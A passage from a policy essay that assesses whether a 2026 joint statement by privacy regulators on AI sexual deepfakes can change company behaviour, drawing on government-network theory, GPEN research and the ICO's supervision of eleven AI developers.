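The American scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter popularised the idea that regulators, judges and legislators increasingly deal directly with their counterparts abroad rather than through foreign ministries. In *A New World Order* (2004), she argued that such "government networks" already "promote convergence, compliance with international agreements, and improved cooperation". On this view, a joint statement would mainly affect regulators, who would come to read their laws in similar ways. Companies would notice later, through national cases.

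Research on privacy authorities supports part of this. In *Networks for Regulation*, Raab (2011) traced how the commissioners developed a common outlook and identity and began to build the infrastructure for enforcement. Sixty-one offices agreed on a text within about two months, which suggests that they now share an outlook, at least on sexual deepfakes.

The evidence on enforcement is weaker. In 2015, Colin Bennett concluded that GPEN had so far been mainly a way for authorities to learn from one another rather than an enforcement network. Most of the joint actions he reviewed began when one or two authorities decided to act, did the legal and technical research, and then looked for support abroad. Three years later, he and Raab thought the world's commissioners might be only slowly gaining the capacity and legitimacy to shape policy.

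Kastlová's survey for the EDPB, a decade after Colin Bennett's article, similarly found that cooperation beyond Europe's common system was infrequent, mostly informal, and concentrated largely in a few countries, especially the UK and Canada. Slaughter's prediction has therefore been more accurate for shared ideas than for shared enforcement.

Critics of government networks also worry about accountability, because officials who agree on a text with foreign colleagues may never have to defend it in their own parliament. Slaughter devoted much of a chapter, *A Just World Order* (2004), to this problem. A joint statement does limited damage to accountability, because a company that disagrees can ignore it and challenge any later enforcement action in court. But the problem would grow with the statement's influence. If companies everywhere began to treat the four principles as rules, people could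 reasonably ask who had been able to comment on the drafts.

Accountability at home can also make authorities reluctant to cooperate. Colin Bennett points out that an office that spends its budget on a global company may face criticism for neglecting local complaints. Authorities also like to take credit for successful cases, which is harder when they share the work.

### The optimists' case

The co-chairs told Jahangir that sharing strategies on enforcement, policy and education was "a more powerful and holistic approach" than working separately. Owen Bennett, the specialist in platform regulation, expects authorities to share intelligence about uncooperative companies as well. If they do, a company that gives one regulator a reassuring figure and another regulator a different one is more likely to get caught.

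National laws weaken this threat. According to the EDPB report, the French authority, which signed the statement, can share information it holds with foreign counterparts, or help them investigate, only under a binding agreement concluded by the French foreign ministry. The Swiss authority, also a signatory, can cooperate formally only if the other side guarantees the same help in return. Authorities can still talk informally, but that probably worries a company less than an exchange of its documents.

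Owen Bennett also expected privacy and online safety regulators to pursue the same failure from different angles, and thought privacy authorities had more mature rules and more experience enforcing them. The ICO and Ofcom are already pursuing X in this way, though both opened their cases before the statement.

The most encouraging claim comes from the ICO, which said in response to an EDPB survey that international cooperation had led companies to withdraw privacy-invasive products from the market. The survey report doesn't identify the products or specify whether the cooperation consisted of joint statements or investigations, so the claim doesn't establish that a statement alone can have this effect.

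### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that signing a statement lets an authority look active without opening a case. Kastlová found that privacy authorities have many overlapping international forums, and that some of their initiatives "appear to have limited enforcement value". This criticism is unfair to the seven signatories that had already taken public steps over Grok, though they also needed the statement least. It applies more to signatories that have done nothing else. Some of them lack the staff or powers to do more, and might realistically have said nothing otherwise. An authority with investigators and the power to fine has less excuse for only signing.

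A better defence of the text's vagueness is that general principles can outlast a particular technology, while a list of banned prompts would soon be out of date. Bennett and Raab discuss this approach, called principles-based regulation, as a possible route for data protection, but acknowledge its "inadequacies and paradoxes". It depends on somebody applying the principles to actual products, and joint letters can help with this. Bennett recounts that in 2013, 36 authorities sent Google questions about Google Glass, its computerised spectacles. He thought such "just explain" letters could be very effective and could prepare the ground for enforcement.

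A harder problem is that the worst companies may ignore the statement. An anonymous developer whose app is made to generate fake nude images of people has no reputation to protect and won't read a statement from privacy regulators. The usual reply is that such a developer relies on more respectable companies, such as app stores and payment companies, to reach its customers. These companies could cite the statement when they drop the app, but there is no known case of one doing so.

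In 2015, a coalition of authorities tried to confront such an operator directly. A Russian website was streaming footage from people's home cameras, and the coalition called on it to shut down and threatened further enforcement. Unlike the 2026 signatories, the coalition had picked a target and told it what to do. Colin Bennett cites the case as an example of how quickly authorities can act together, but he doesn't report whether the site closed.

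### One authority with legal powers

On 8 October 2026, the ICO reported the results of two years of scrutiny of AI developers. Its work is a useful comparison with the joint statement because the ICO also relied mainly on persuasion, but it dealt with named companies and could fine them.

The ICO's work began in January 2024 with a consultation on generative AI that drew more than 200 responses. At the end of that year, the ICO's Stephen Almond reported that the industry seriously lacked transparency, especially about training data, and publicly told developers to explain how they use people's information (Almond, 2024, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*). Like the joint statement, this was a general call to an industry. The ICO evidently didn't think the call was enough, because in 2025 it set up a programme to supervise particular companies.

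According to Stan, the ICO chose 11 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. It considered each company's risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. Ten have made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All of these except Stability AI are foreign companies. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened the formal Grok investigation.

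*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training on personal data, be open about it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. These expectations are also fairly general, but the ICO put them to specific companies and says it is monitoring whether they keep their promises.

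The published examples of change are modest. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes their data at different stages of developing a model. It also reports that Apple has said it will add details about its training data and exclusion filters to its privacy documents, including the assessment in which it weighs its own interests against those of the people concerned. Both examples concern what the companies write down, not how they train their models. The ICO also mentions stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards, but the press accounts don't show which companies have introduced them.

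Some earlier results went beyond paperwork to changes in conduct. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) credited the regulator's engagement with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including pausing some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

Even with its powers, the ICO didn't settle the most difficult question, which is whether the way the companies train models complies with UK law. It acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance, and is raising the matter with the government. Two years of supervision did apparently get the companies to explain themselves better.

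The comparison with the joint statement is imperfect. The ICO's programme dealt mainly with training data, while the signatories were concerned with the pictures people make with finished products. A clearer privacy policy is much easier to deliver than a filter that stops sexual deepfakes. The ICO had two years, whereas the statement was less than eight months old when the ICO reported its results. The companies were also dealing with EU regulators at the same time, so the ICO can't claim all the credit. Most of the evidence of its success comes from the ICO itself. xAI, the company whose tool prompted the statement, left before the programme could show whether supervision works on a developer that disputes its responsibility.
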